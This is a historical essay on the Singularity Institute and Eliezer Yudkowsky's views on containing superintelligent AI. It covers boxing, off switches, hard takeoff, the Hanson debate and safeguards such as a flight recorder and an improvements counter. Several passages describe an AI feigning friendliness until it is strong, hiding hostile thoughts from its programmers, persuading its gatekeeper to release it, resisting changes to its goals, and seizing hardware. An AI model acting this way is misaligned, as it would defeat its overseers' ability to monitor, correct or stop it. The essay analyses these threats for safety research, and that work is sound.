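# The Singularity Institute and Eliezer Yudkowsky on containing superintelligent AI, from 2001 onward

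## The Institute and the idea of a sealed AI before 2001

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. The Institute, an American non-profit research organisation known since 2013 as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies what may happen when machines become more intelligent than the people who build them. From early on it has held that locking up such a machine could not make it safe. Both the proposal to lock it up and doubts about that proposal are older than the Institute.

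Yudkowsky was twenty and self-taught when the Institute began, and for several years he was its only full-time researcher. As late as 2011, its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. The Institute first aimed to speed up the arrival of AI and only later became concerned with the danger.

Most of the early argument took place on two mailing lists. The Extropians list, launched in 1991, belonged to a circle of technological optimists who expected science to remake the human condition. Yudkowsky started the smaller SL4 list around 2000 and named it after "shock level 4", the top of his scale for how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly. Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the Institute, credits the Extropians with hundreds of discussions in which important ideas about AI first came up. But Muehlhauser (2012) explains in *AI Risk & Opportunity* that subscribers had agreed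 to keep the early posts private, and nobody can publish them now without asking everyone involved. He wrote that the private period ended in 1998, then conceded that he probably had the year wrong after a reader found posts from 1996 and 1997 in the public archive. It may therefore be impossible to establish who first proposed sealing up an AI on that list and who first objected.

### The basic terms

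The early texts are about superintelligence, a mind far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. They assume it will come from a seed AI, which is an AI built to understand and improve its own program. A seed AI might start out as a mediocre programmer, rewrite a wasteful step in its own search routine, and use the time saved to find a harder improvement that it would have missed before. Its ability grows faster and faster if each improvement makes the next one easier, but the process peters out if each makes the next one harder.

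A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human level to superintelligence within weeks or hours. For example, a system might match a competent engineer one Monday and outclass every living engineer by the next. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) describes the alternative, a soft takeoff, as slower and more incremental, ending in fairly stable machines that do not go through exponential cycles of self-improvement.

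Yudkowsky used simple arithmetic to show how computing progress could accelerate itself in *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he put online in 1996, when he was seventeen. He assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that computers of human ability take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed has, in theory, no limit. The weak point is the premise that only the speed of thinking limits progress, since chip factories and laboratory experiments do not run faster just because their designers think faster.

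The speed of takeoff matters a lot for any plan to contain an AI. In a soft takeoff, the keepers could find flaws in their containment while the AI was only slightly smarter than they are, then build a better version. In a hard takeoff, they would have only days, and no earlier experience containing a less capable AI.

Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose own goals lead it to benefit people and not harm them. A delivery robot that stops short of a child is friendly in this sense, at least on that point, if it stops because the child's safety is one of its goals. If a sensor stopped it by cutting power to the motor, the restraint would come from outside, and the robot's goals might have nothing to do with children.

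Boxing means running an AI on isolated hardware with a narrow channel, often text only, to the people who run it. A simple version would be a computer in a locked room with no network connection and one terminal, where an operator types questions and reads the replies. Boxing is the main example of containment, which covers any measure that limits what an AI can do, regardless of its goals.

### Confinement before the Institute

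The oldest form of containment in this literature is the off switch. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 passage in which Alan Turing granted that thinking machines might be kept subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but did not consider whether the machines would allow it. He added that humans would still feel greatly humbled as a species.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, came closer to that question over the following two decades. In 1959 he wrote that the important thing would be to give such machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) wanted there eventually to be only one "futuristic oracle", controlled by the United Nations, because several machines might come into conflict. He also noticed that a selfish machine might refuse to design a better replacement, and he suggested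 letting it improve itself instead. This is the basic idea of seed AI, which Good presented as a convenience.

Good made his best-known statement in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and most of it concerns how a brain might work. The famous passage defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

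That condition reflects Good's expectation that the machine itself would supply the method of control, which means it has to be cooperative before anyone has control over it. He did not describe a physical barrier or an off switch. Docility would nearly solve the problem by itself, and without it the machine's advice on how to restrain it would be worth little. Good did not say where the docility would come from. Later writers have often left the condition out, as Gizmodo has pointed out, which turns his conditional hope into a flat prediction. The Institute's own *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* ends its quotation just before the condition.

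By 1970 Good had turned against the simplest safeguard, which was to have people stand ready to cut the machine's power. In a paper that Muehlhauser quotes at length, he argued that people would be taking the machine's recommendations, including some about its own operation, and that over time these could determine who stood at the switch and whether they wanted to use it. He concluded that people should keep an eye on the machine's "motivation", as they do with politicians. He also proposed an association to study the matter and hoped that the safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980.

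Later authors credit the case for confinement to K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote about machinery built atom by atom. His *Engines of Creation* (1986) describes confinement most clearly in its discussion of replicators, microscopic machines that copy themselves. Drexler wrote that the group that first builds them could keep them behind multiple walls or in laboratories in space. It could also give them counters that stop them after a fixed number of copies, or make them depend on synthetic "vitamins" found only in the laboratory. A page of the Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* restates the book's proposal of a sealed assembler lab and explains that, to a device a thousandth of a millimetre across, a wall one centimetre thick would be like a wall kilometres thick to a person.

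Drexler wrote that containing simple replicators this way "seems no great challenge", because they have no intelligence and nobody would design them to escape. He thought it would be harder to keep people from stealing them, because thieves are intelligent. By that reasoning, his confidence in walls does not extend to a superintelligence, which would also be an intelligent opponent.

For AI, the same part of the book relies mainly on redundancy. Drexler's example is a bridge that needs five cables, each of which snaps about once a year and takes a day to replace. With six cables the bridge lasts about ten years, and with ten it lasts more than ten million. (The web edition includes a note that a reader found a problem in the mathematics, but the principle does not depend on the exact figures.) Several AI systems of different design could check one another in the same way, and Drexler expected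 that people could make them trustworthy "at least by human standards". The calculation holds only if the parts fail independently. Drexler himself warned that a dozen parts are useless if they share a fatal design error, and his answer was to have different people build them on different principles. Unlike cables, AI systems might also collude, so it is harder to judge whether minds much cleverer than their builders would stay independent.

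The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge discussed these ideas together at a NASA symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He read Drexler as arguing that people could restrain superhuman devices with rules or physical confinement, and so examine and use their results safely. Vinge called this Good's machine "with a dose of caution", but judged confinement "intrinsically impractical".

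Vinge argued against physical confinement with a thought experiment in which you are shut in your house, with limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly than you do. Within a few years of your own time, he wrote, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. One minute for the masters would be nearly two years for you, so your escape might take only a few minutes of their time. Vinge considered this the milder case, because the prisoner is only a human-like mind running very fast, which he called "weakly superhuman". He thought that a mind better in kind would be as far from it as a person is from a dog with a sped-up brain.

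His objection to the other kind of confinement, rules built into the mind itself, was economic. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition between people would favour the dangerous model.

Vinge's house analogy makes the communication channel the weak point of a sealed AI, however strong the walls, and this remained the centre of the debate for decades. A sealed machine is useful only if people act on its output, including some advice they could not have worked out themselves. The prisoner's speed gives him time to think, but it does not give his masters a reason to follow advice they cannot check. They could also ask narrow questions or discard most of the answers. Vinge did not consider how much these precautions would help, or how much less useful they would make the machine. He also assumed that an AI would want to escape,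 as a human prisoner would.

### Yudkowsky's view from 1996 to 2000

Yudkowsky took the idea of the Singularity, the point at which minds greater than human take over the course of events, from Vinge's writing, but he did not share Vinge's fear of a confined AI. In *Staring into the Singularity* he wanted to reach that point as soon as possible, because roughly 150,000 people die every day. He also feared that weapons built from Drexler's molecular machines might arrive before AI, which gave him another reason to hurry.

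Yudkowsky trusted the machine because of an argument about morality, which he set out most fully in a 1999 document, *Frequently Asked Questions about the Meaning of Life*. He argued that either some goal is right for every mind that understands it, or no such goal exists. If none exists, nothing anyone does matters, so that possibility cannot count for or against any plan. If one does exist, humans have not found it, but a superintelligence could, and would then pursue it. He concluded that the best thing a person can do is help build a superintelligence.

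The argument depends mainly on its second step, which is clearest in symbols. Let *p* be the probability that such a goal exists. The value of any action is *p* times its value if the goal exists, plus (1 − *p*) times zero. Actions then rank in the same order whether *p* is 0.9 or 0.001, so a person who thinks objective morality very unlikely should still act as though it were certain.

On these premises, there is no reason to box the AI. If there is a right thing to do, the machine knows it better than its gatekeeper, the person who talks to a boxed AI and can release it, so confinement only keeps the better judge from acting. If there is no right thing to do, nothing the machine does after its release is worse than anything else. Good had made a milder suggestion in 1982, that one might first build an ultraintelligent machine and then ask it to solve the problems of philosophy, including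 ethics. People would at least hear the answer from Good's machine, while Yudkowsky's would find the answer and carry it out.

Two of the steps are weak. Someone can understand what is right without wanting to do it, as a swindler may understand a lecture on ethics. The zero is also assigned too quickly. Even if the universe contains no goal that binds every mind, people still care whether they and their children live, and a plan that gives this no weight ignores the case in which they most need protection.

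Yudkowsky first gave ground on the second of these, by his own account in a series of autobiographical blog posts from 2008. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* he recalls that around 2000 he started to plan for the possibility, which he then thought unlikely, that life had no meaning of the required sort. The machine would then have no goal to discover, and its makers would have to give it one. He called this work a contingency plan and did not admit that his old argument was wrong. But the work had him thinking full-time about how a machine gets a goal, and it let him doubt his earlier view without concluding that the whole enterprise was lost.

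He took longer to recognize the first weakness. *My Naturalistic Awakening*, another post in the series, describes how he came to see intelligence as the power to steer events toward any target. A mind with that power may understand human morality completely and have no reason to act on it. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he traced the original mistake to treating "right" as another word for an argument that would compel any mind.

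Yudkowsky wrote these recollections eight years later to teach readers about errors of reasoning, so they may make the stages of his thinking seem neater than they were. The starting point is certain, because the essays from the 1990s are still available. By 2001, when he published *Creating Friendly AI*, he thought an AI's makers had to design its goals carefully. He still saw no use in sealing the AI, but he now needed a different reason for that view.

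## Creating Friendly AI (2001): why constraint was ruled out

The new reason for ruling out constraint, given in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), was that restraints hold only while an AI is weak, so a design that depends on them will fail once the AI becomes strong. The Institute released the document on 15 June 2001, after circulating several drafts. Most of its roughly 210 printed pages are about how to build an AI that wants to help people and keeps wanting to as it rewrites itself. Drexler, who had himself trusted walls and redundancy, wrote a sentence of praise that appears at the front.

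### The design rule

Yudkowsky was writing about any AI advanced enough to make plans in the real world, including one that later becomes far more intelligent than its makers. He therefore ruled out any solution that relies on the AI "having limited intelligence or believing false information", because it might work very well at first but would "fail utterly in the long term". For example, if programmers kept an AI honest by telling it that a hidden monitor would catch every lie, the method would stop working once the AI worked out that there was no monitor.

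Yudkowsky added that it is "conservative" to assume that nobody can forcibly constrain an AI. This is an assumption for designers to plan around, which is weaker than a claim that constraint is impossible. He used a toll bridge to explain what he meant by "conservative". A cautious accountant assumes that half as many people as expected will drive across, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, a cautious forecaster expects AI to advance slowly, while a cautious designer prepares for it to advance fast.

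He listed such contrasts in two tables. These are the pairs that bear most directly on containment:

| What a designer might like to assume | What a designer should assume |
|---|---|
| The AI takes months or years to surpass humans. | It reaches superintelligence in weeks or hours. |
| It needs the human economy and has to cooperate to survive. | It has its own molecular manufacturing and does not need people. |
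| Someone can pull the plug on the first version. | The first version must get through with no unrecoverable error. |
| People can observe its thinking and know that it is Friendly. | Its thinking is opaque, and it could probably hide hostile thoughts. |
| It lacks the skill to rewrite its own goals. | It understands its goals and can change any of them. |

A designer who accepts the right-hand column gives up the off switch that Turing had in mind. Oversight, where people inspect an AI's behaviour or thinking and can correct or stop it, also becomes unreliable, because the AI can hide what they are looking for.

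The bridge comparison supports building a strong bridge, but it doesn't justify leaving off the guard rails. The tables alone show that containment should not be the only protection, but it would take a further argument to show that containment is useless or harmful. Yudkowsky also conceded that designers can keep adding pessimistic assumptions until the problem becomes impossible, so they need some way to decide which dangers to plan for.

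### A one-in-a-thousand chance

Yudkowsky decided by comparing the stakes. An AI that runs a city's traffic is responsible for the lives of "a few million drivers and pedestrians", while an AI with advanced nanotechnology could affect billions of people and the whole human future. He calculated that a 0.1% chance of the second AI should weigh as much as the certainty of the first.

The calculation can be reconstructed by letting *N* be the number of people the powerful AI endangers, *n* the number the traffic system endangers, and *p* the probability that the powerful AI arrives. The two risks are equal when *pN* = *n*. With six billion people in the world and six million in the city's traffic, *p* is 6 million ÷ 6 billion, or 0.001. Yudkowsky said that he did not believe in settling such questions purely by arithmetic, but he thought the calculation illustrated a valid point, that people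 should prepare according to the stakes as well as the odds.

But the same arithmetic can favour containment. If a locked room had a 0.1% chance of holding a hostile superintelligence that would otherwise kill everyone, it would save six million lives on average. Anyone who rejects containment has to show that its chance of working is far smaller than 0.1%, or that building the room makes a disaster more likely in some other way.

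Yudkowsky did not really need the calculation to justify planning for a hard takeoff, his worst case, because he also thought it "actually the most likely scenario". Anyone who doubts that forecast has less reason to give up on containment.

### The adversarial attitude

Yudkowsky's argument that restraint does harm begins with human psychology. People expect a captive to resent captivity because humans evolved resentment, and the urge to overthrow a chief, over millions of years in groups where status decided who ate and who had children. He wrote that such complicated instincts would no more appear in a program by themselves than pizzas would start growing on palm trees, so although an AI might do terrible things, it would not do them out of buried anger at its masters.

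Yudkowsky called the habit of treating an AI as an opponent to be restrained the "adversarial attitude". He argued that it leads people to pile up safeguards against a rebellious AI, and so to guard against the wrong failure. *What is Friendly AI?*, a short introduction to the same ideas, compares imposing Friendliness against resistance to "charging an open door". It also warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that, without resistance, one can specify any goals at all and walk away.

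Stories about wishes show the same habit. In some, a resentful genie obeys the letter of a wish and twists its meaning. In others, a golem (a clay servant in Jewish folklore) misunderstands what its master wants and polishes the dishes until they are as thin as paper. The usual response is to word the order more carefully. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody needs careful wording to cross a street. A person who decides to cross doesn't pave it over by mistake, because the decision and the understanding of it come from the same mind. He wanted an AI that would arrive at the kind wish by itself, and he called this agreement between maker and machine "unity of will". He joked that a programmer who started to think about "controlling" the AI would lose their licence.

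Yudkowsky repeated his central claim throughout *Creating Friendly AI*: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." He allowed safeguards that the AI itself would agree to, but thought barriers against an unwilling AI addressed events long after the real failure.

Yudkowsky opposed most regulation of AI on similar grounds. Every proposal he had heard would require some "unbreakable" or "nontamperable" feature, and he expected a legislature to choose whichever rule sounded most absolute. He also doubted that a court could check whether programmers had achieved unity of will.

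Yudkowsky was right to reject the comparison with human rebels, but by his own account of goals, an AI could work against its confinement without resenting it. He observed that certain intermediate aims are useful for a great many final goals. They include becoming more capable, keeping one's present goals, and turning all available matter, even human bodies, into computing hardware. One of his examples is an AI that takes apart the solar system to get enough computing power to settle the Riemann hypothesis. If that AI were in a locked room, it would have a motive to get out even if it had no feelings about its keepers.

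Whether "already lost" is true also depends on how capable the AI is when it turns hostile. If it is still less able than its keepers, confinement may give them time to notice and shut it down. Yudkowsky's sentence is much more convincing for a superintelligence, and a hard takeoff leaves little time before the AI becomes one.

### Rules in the code, and Gandhi

Programmers might instead restrain an AI by writing rules into its program that it cannot break. The best-known example is the Three Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, which require a robot, in order of priority, to avoid harming people, obey them, and protect itself. Yudkowsky argued that no such rule would last in a seed AI.

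Yudkowsky argued that if someone replaces a seed AI's fast method for sorting lists with a slow one, the AI will change it back when it notices. If someone also erases its memory of the fast method, the AI will eventually reinvent it because the method is useful. It would have no such reason to reinvent a rule that serves none of its goals. He also imagined a piece of code that makes the AI believe the sky is green, whatever its cameras show. A young AI would believe it, but a mature one would examine where its beliefs came from, find the fault and repair it. To keep the false belief in place, the programmers would have to forbid the AI to examine it, then protect that prohibition with another, and so on, until they feared every gain in the AI's intelligence. Yudkowsky called this the "Adversarial Swamp".

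Yudkowsky extended this idea by claiming that "code has no privileged status." He wanted the AI to treat each line of its own program as evidence that some fallible programmer once thought the line a good idea, which it could weigh like any other evidence. Writing a craving for ice cream into the program would have no more effect than typing a message to the AI saying that it ought to crave ice cream.

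This is a feature of the design he recommended, and other AIs may lack it. His table of assumptions includes an easier case, in which the AI runs on neural networks it cannot inspect and lacks the skill to rewrite its goals. The argument also concerns only software. He stated the conclusion broadly, as "You cannot coerce a self-modifying AI", but rewriting its own program does not get an AI out of a locked room. His reasoning here is therefore an argument against Asimov's laws but not against boxing.

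Yudkowsky argued that programmers need not block an AI's access to its own goals, because the AI would judge any proposed change by the goals it already has. The programmers' task is to make it see bad changes as bad. In the book's FAQ, he answered the objection that an AI able to rewrite anything could presumably delete its kindness by asking why Gandhi, who had free will, did not choose to be evil. Gandhi could have changed, but he cared about people, and people would have been hurt if he had.

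The answer explains why an AI would keep good goals, but it applies equally to bad ones. For the same reason, a contented tyrant would refuse a pill that would turn him into Gandhi. The AI will tend to keep whatever goals it has when it becomes able to protect them, so its makers may have only one chance to get them right.

### The basement passage

Yudkowsky dealt with physical confinement in a single sentence, in a part of the book about preparing for a takeoff that comes too early. He had just argued that when a takeoff becomes possible depends on computing power and the AI's skill at rewriting itself, not on how much it has learned about kindness, so the takeoff could come first. He then wrote that an unfriendly AI beyond human level "probably counts as a total loss for humanity" even if it is "locked in a basement with no Internet access" and connected only to a VT100, a text terminal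 of the late 1970s, and that the loss would be definite if the AI were loose on the Internet.

The words "probably" and "definitely" imply a small advantage for the basement, which Yudkowsky did not discuss. He also did not argue for the claim. He introduced it with "for the moment, let's just take it that", and said that the consequences of failure belonged to the theory of the Singularity, not the theory of Friendly AI. He asked readers to accept the claim so he could move on to his conclusion that any work on Friendliness has to come before the AI surpasses humans.

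Other passages in the book come close to giving a reason. In a list of film clichés, Yudkowsky rated as fairly realistic the idea that a new AI could take over the world's computer networks in five minutes, because people are bad at network security. But this would not help an AI without network access. His idea of the Bayesian Boundary is more relevant. He used the term for the stage at which an AI understands its programmers so well that it can predict anything they might say to it. Such an AI might also be able to work out what would persuade its gatekeeper. Yudkowsky used the idea to discuss how an AI should treat instructions it can foresee, and did not connect it with the basement.

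Even with that connection, the argument would have a gap, because a predictable person can still refuse to open a door, and the AI's keepers could limit what they read or leave the terminal switched off. Vinge's 1993 example of a prisoner who gives "helpful advice" had the same gap. Yudkowsky first tried to fill it with evidence in 2002, when he played a boxed AI in two experiments.

### Hanson's objection to a hard takeoff

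Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, challenged the assumption that an AI would improve itself quickly in a series of blog posts in late 2008, and Yudkowsky replied in his own. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is their word for an AI's sudden rise through self-improvement.

Hanson understood Yudkowsky to mean that one AI could go from unimportant to ruling the world in about a week. He estimated that its abilities would have to grow by more than twenty factors of ten, which is more than sixty doublings, or about one every two and a half hours. Hanson thought history pointed to a jump in growth within a century, but one that would take several years and involve the whole world economy.

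Hanson gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools, which would help his team build better tools still. In 1968 the team astonished an audience by demonstrating the mouse, video conferencing and linked text. But it never pulled far ahead of everyone else, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community and spread through it.

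Hanson thought the same would be true of AI. If progress comes mostly from accumulating knowledge that developers can share, many AIs will improve together. One AI could leave the rest behind only if its makers had a run of powerful insights that nobody else had. Twenty insights that each doubled its ability would make it about a million times more capable, which Hanson considered nowhere near enough.

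Yudkowsky replied that self-improvement behaves like a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement leads, on average, to *k* further improvements. If *k* is 0.5, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 improvements, and the process dies out. If *k* is 1.1, each round is bigger than the last, and the hundredth is about 12,500 times the size of the first. He thought diminishing returns were unlikely to have exactly the strength needed to keep an AI between these two outcomes and produce a gentle rise.

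The speed of the rise depends on how long each round takes as well as on *k*. If *k* is 1.1 and a round takes a month, the rate of improvement doubles about every seven months, which is fast for an economy but slow enough for people to react. Yudkowsky cited hardware speed as a reason to expect short rounds. A neuron fires about a hundred times a second, while a processor of the time ran at two billion cycles a second and could go through some 10<sup>15</sup> steps in a week. He also argued that humans are not a natural upper limit, since evolution haphazardly built the human brain from something much like a chimpanzee's. Hanson granted that the brain could be improved, but didn't see this as a reason to expect the improvements to come quickly.

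Another of Yudkowsky's replies suggests a use for containment. He described an AI on a thousand processors that expects to need fifty years to make the changes it has in mind. It could go much faster by renting more machines or taking over badly defended ones on the Internet, but keeping it in a sealed room would prevent both. Yudkowsky thought an AI could also take off without this extra hardware. If it did need the hardware, though, boxing would slow the takeoff that is supposed to make boxing hopeless.

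The two also argued about how an AI could turn intelligence into physical power. Hanson said it would have trouble building what it needed without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with somewhat better social skills than a human could invent cover stories or offer bribes, and that it might need little more than a few proteins ordered from a laboratory. Hanson was struck by the "extreme degree of intelligence postulated" for a machine only a week old. Yudkowsky's reply is closer to an argument for the basement passage than anything in the 2001 book, but the AI would still need someone outside to fill the order.

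In one of his last posts, Yudkowsky said that his case did not require a takeoff in a week and that a takeoff over two years would be enough. Two years would give the people containing an AI much more time, in which they could study many versions of it and correct the problems they found. Yudkowsky thought the extra time would not save them because no amount of testing can guarantee that an AI has taken on the right values. Hanson, summarizing this view, wrote that an AI's values while it is weak "say little about its values when strong". This is a better argument against relying on containment than the argument from speed, because it also applies to a slow takeoff. The extra time still has some value, though, because testing may reveal that an AI is dangerous even if it cannot prove that the AI is safe.

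Yudkowsky also denied that people would be safe if many AIs became powerful at the same time, because the AIs could easily agree to cut slow, defenceless humans out of their economy. Hanson thought the AIs would hold back for fear of damaging the property rights that kept the peace among them. He wanted developers to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for any harm their AIs did, and he expected insurers to test the systems and slow down the risky ones. This is also an outside constraint, and it works only if both the party that owes compensation and the party owed it survive the disaster.

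### Relying on goals instead

Yudkowsky was willing to give up constraint in 2001 because he thought he had a better approach. In his design, the AI treats what the programmers say about Friendliness as evidence about it, not as its definition. For example, a programmer might type "You have been Fierndly" and then correct the spelling. From cases like this, the AI would learn that the programmer's keystrokes express an intention and can be wrong. Later it would learn that the programmer's beliefs can be wrong too. An AI that wanted to be Friendly could then correct its makers' mistakes. Yudkowsky expected all this to take at most a tenth of the programming effort needed for the rest of the AI.

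Yudkowsky also expected the AI and its makers to increasingly agree as they learned. If one thinks the sky is sea-green and the other turquoise, both will move closer to the true colour as they get more information. Moral disagreements may not shrink this way, because two people can agree on every fact about a case and still differ over what is right. His answer was to base the AI's morality on the mental processes that all humans share for forming moral views. He did not establish that those processes would lead everyone to the same views.

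Yudkowsky's own cautious assumptions make this harder still. They include programmers who make basic philosophical errors and an AI whose thinking nobody can read. The AI's goals could then be wrong without anyone knowing, which is when its makers would most want a barrier that did not depend on its goodwill.

By 2008 Yudkowsky was much less confident that building Friendly AI would be easy. In the debate with Hanson, he called it technically difficult, warned that a single misstep could be fatal, and described an unfriendly AI as the default result of a takeoff. He now wanted a guarantee that the AI's goals would survive a billion successive changes to its program. Even if each change had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the goals, they would have only about a 37% chance of surviving them all.

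In 2001 Yudkowsky set containment aside in favour of a method he thought feasible. In 2008 he thought the method extremely hard but still did not return to containment, so his position depended more than before on the claim about the basement.

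## The safeguards the Institute did propose, 2001 to 2004

In 2001, Yudkowsky argued against restraining an AI with safeguards it would want to defeat. In the same book, he proposed other safeguards that he thought a Friendly AI would want to keep. Most were forms of oversight that would let programmers find out what the AI had been thinking and halt it if it began to improve too fast.

Yudkowsky thought that blocking an AI from modifying part of its own code would probably work in the early stages of any AI, but not in the long term. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had done this with Eurisko, a program he wrote to discover new rules of thumb, which could change its own code. One rule it invented earned nearly the highest possible score by listing itself as a discoverer of every promising idea, so Lenat sealed off a small layer of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

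### Why an AI would agree to be checked

Yudkowsky concluded that safeguards for a mature AI need the AI's consent. He expected an AI to consent to more than minimal safeguards, since he thought people argue about trust so much mainly because everyone favours themselves. If John Doe says that his philosophy is to look out for John Doe, Sally Smith hears advice to look out for Sally Smith. But Yudkowsky thought that two people with no stake in the matter should largely agree on how far to trust a third.

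Yudkowsky expected an AI to judge itself as it would judge any other machine, because it would have no evolved bias in its own favour. It would recommend safeguards for a new and untested AI of similar design, so it should recommend the same ones for itself. This shared judgment is the basis of "unity of will", which also requires the programmers to drop the adversarial attitude and stop expecting the AI to put itself first.

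The AI could accept even a safeguard that hindered it, provided the safeguard would hinder an unfriendly AI much more. Let *q* be the chance that the AI's goals have gone wrong, *c* the harm done by hindering a Friendly AI, and *b* the harm the safeguard prevents if the AI is unfriendly. The safeguard is worth having when *qb* is greater than (1 − *q*)*c*. If *b* is a thousand times *c*, this holds once *q* exceeds about 0.1%.

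Yudkowsky also wanted a young AI to object as strongly as it could to human decisions that looked wrong to it, but then to follow them. Programmers make mistakes, but a young AI has very little common sense, and a more mature one could later repair any human error that was not permanent.

The agreement lasts only as long as the AI shares its makers' idea of harm. An AI whose goals had changed could work out the same probabilities from the same facts and still conclude that the safeguard protected the wrong side. The programmers and the AI would therefore have to set up the safeguards while the AI was still Friendly.

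### The rule against concealment

The main rule Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to accept was "Never try to conceal your actions or cognitive state from your human programmers." He argued that programmers correct an AI by watching it, forming a picture of its goals, comparing that picture with their own better understanding of Friendliness, and making a change. An AI that wants to become Friendlier therefore has a reason to want every step to go well. He wrote that it would see hiding something from the programmers as shooting itself in the foot.

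Hiding would be right in one case, if the programmers had misunderstood the AI and were about to damage goals that were in fact good. But an AI that had gone wrong could reason in exactly the same way. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI decide in advance whether to allow concealment, knowing only that some future version of itself would believe it was justified. He thought it both more likely and more disastrous that this future version had gone wrong than that the programmers had. If, say, ninety out of a hundred such versions would be mistaken, the present AI should want a safeguard that stops all hundred, including the ten that are right.

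The rule would stop the AI from lying, disabling the controls that let programmers change it, or presenting accurate data in a misleading way. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to understand the reasons for the rule so thoroughly that it would work the rule out again if someone deleted it.

He conceded that the rule does little by itself. An AI that has stopped being Friendly probably won't care about it, and an AI Friendly enough to obey it may not need it. The rule's main value is that a Friendly AI would help its makers prepare in case it changed, for instance by building a record of its thoughts that it could not later alter.

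### The flight recorder

The most thorough record Yudkowsky described was a "flight recorder", which would store every input the AI ever received, including each keystroke and each change to its code, with timing accurate to one tick of the processor's clock. It would need hardware that always does the same thing given the same inputs. Anyone with suitable hardware could then replay the AI's history and recover its exact state at any moment.

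Yudkowsky expected an AI that turned hostile while it was still weak to pretend to be Friendly until it became superintelligent. Without a recorder, the programmers would have to notice the change in the short time between the AI's decision to hide its plans and its success in hiding them. A recorder would let them look for that moment years later with tools invented since, so the AI would have to hide its intentions from every tool that people might ever build. A complete replay would also prove that nobody had secretly tampered with the AI.

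To be fully effective, the recorder would have to run from the first moments of an organisation's first AI, because later versions might inherit that AI's concepts or memories. It would write to storage that neither the AI nor the staff could alter, and copy incoming data before the data reached anything the AI controlled.

Replaying the AI's whole history would take as much computing as the AI had used since it began, so checking a three-year-old project might take another three years. People would also have to write the analysis tools without the AI's help. Yudkowsky thought that only very large and well-funded projects could afford this, and that the Institute would not be one of them at the start. He also thought a recorder would reduce anxiety far more than it reduced risk.

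That judgment seems too dismissive, since a recorder is one of the few safeguards in the book that would keep working after the AI's goals had changed. The more serious problem is that people might not be able to understand the thoughts they recovered, even from a perfect copy.

His less demanding version was the "poor man's flight recorder". The AI and its programmers would together build a subsystem that summarised the AI's thoughts in human-readable form and saved the summaries to storage the AI could not change. It would work only if the AI's wish to hide something showed up in the summaries, a person reading them could recognise it, and the system recorded it before the AI began hiding anything. He also recommended frequent backups of the whole AI, which would at least force a deceptive AI to disguise its plans in every copy.

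### Testing a corrupted copy

Yudkowsky also wanted to know whether an AI would stay Friendly under conditions that its makers had not foreseen. He proposed a "wisdom tournament", in which the AI would work out how it would have behaved with false information, damaged software, or even an instinct to kill. He thought it would be "vastly unsafe" to run an altered copy of the AI and watch what it did. A sandbox, a software enclosure meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it, would in his view add only "one small barrier".

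Yudkowsky's best idea was for the AI to imagine the altered version of itself while reading all of that version's thoughts, and to stop if that version began planning to get out. He proposed one layer of safeguards for problems twice as bad as anyone expected, and a second for problems ten times as bad. If the first layer ever failed, he thought the programmers should give up the tests or at least strengthen the second layer.

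Yudkowsky was willing to consider this form of containment because the keeper, unlike a human guarding a superintelligence, would be as intelligent as the mind it contained and able to read its thoughts.

### The improvements counter

The simplest safeguard in the book is a counter that records how often an AI improves itself. Yudkowsky imagined a primitive program, somewhat like Eurisko, that makes about 1,000 improvements on a normal day. Each new rule of thumb, successful adjustment or discovery counts as one. In his first version, the program would call the programmers, save its state and shut down if it made 50,000 improvements within 24 hours. He then suggested counting the improvements made since a programmer last looked at the system and approved it, with several thresholds:

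| Improvements since the last approval | Response |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | The programmers receive an early alert. |
| 50,000 | The AI stops trying to improve itself and calls the programmers. |
| 51,000 | The AI saves its state and shuts down. |
| 51,050 | Separate emergency code shuts it down. |

If the programmers approve the day's work every evening, the count never gets much above 1,000. If they all take a two-week holiday, it reaches about 14,000, which sets off the alert but does not stop the AI. If the program starts making 10,000 improvements an hour, the alert comes after one hour and the stop after five. If it kept going at that rate despite the stop, it would reach the shutdown threshold six minutes later and the emergency threshold 18 seconds after that. Yudkowsky wanted the program to check the count after every improvement, because a fast computer could change a great deal in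 an hour.

He left a gap of 1,000 between the stop and the shutdown because some learning might continue automatically. The emergency code was for an AI old enough to understand the thresholds but too young to know all its own code. Such an AI would accept the stop and the first shutdown as goals. In his example, further growth has a value of +1,000 to the AI until the count reaches 50,000, then −100, and then −10,000 past 51,000. Earlier improvements keep their value, so the AI has no reason to undo them.

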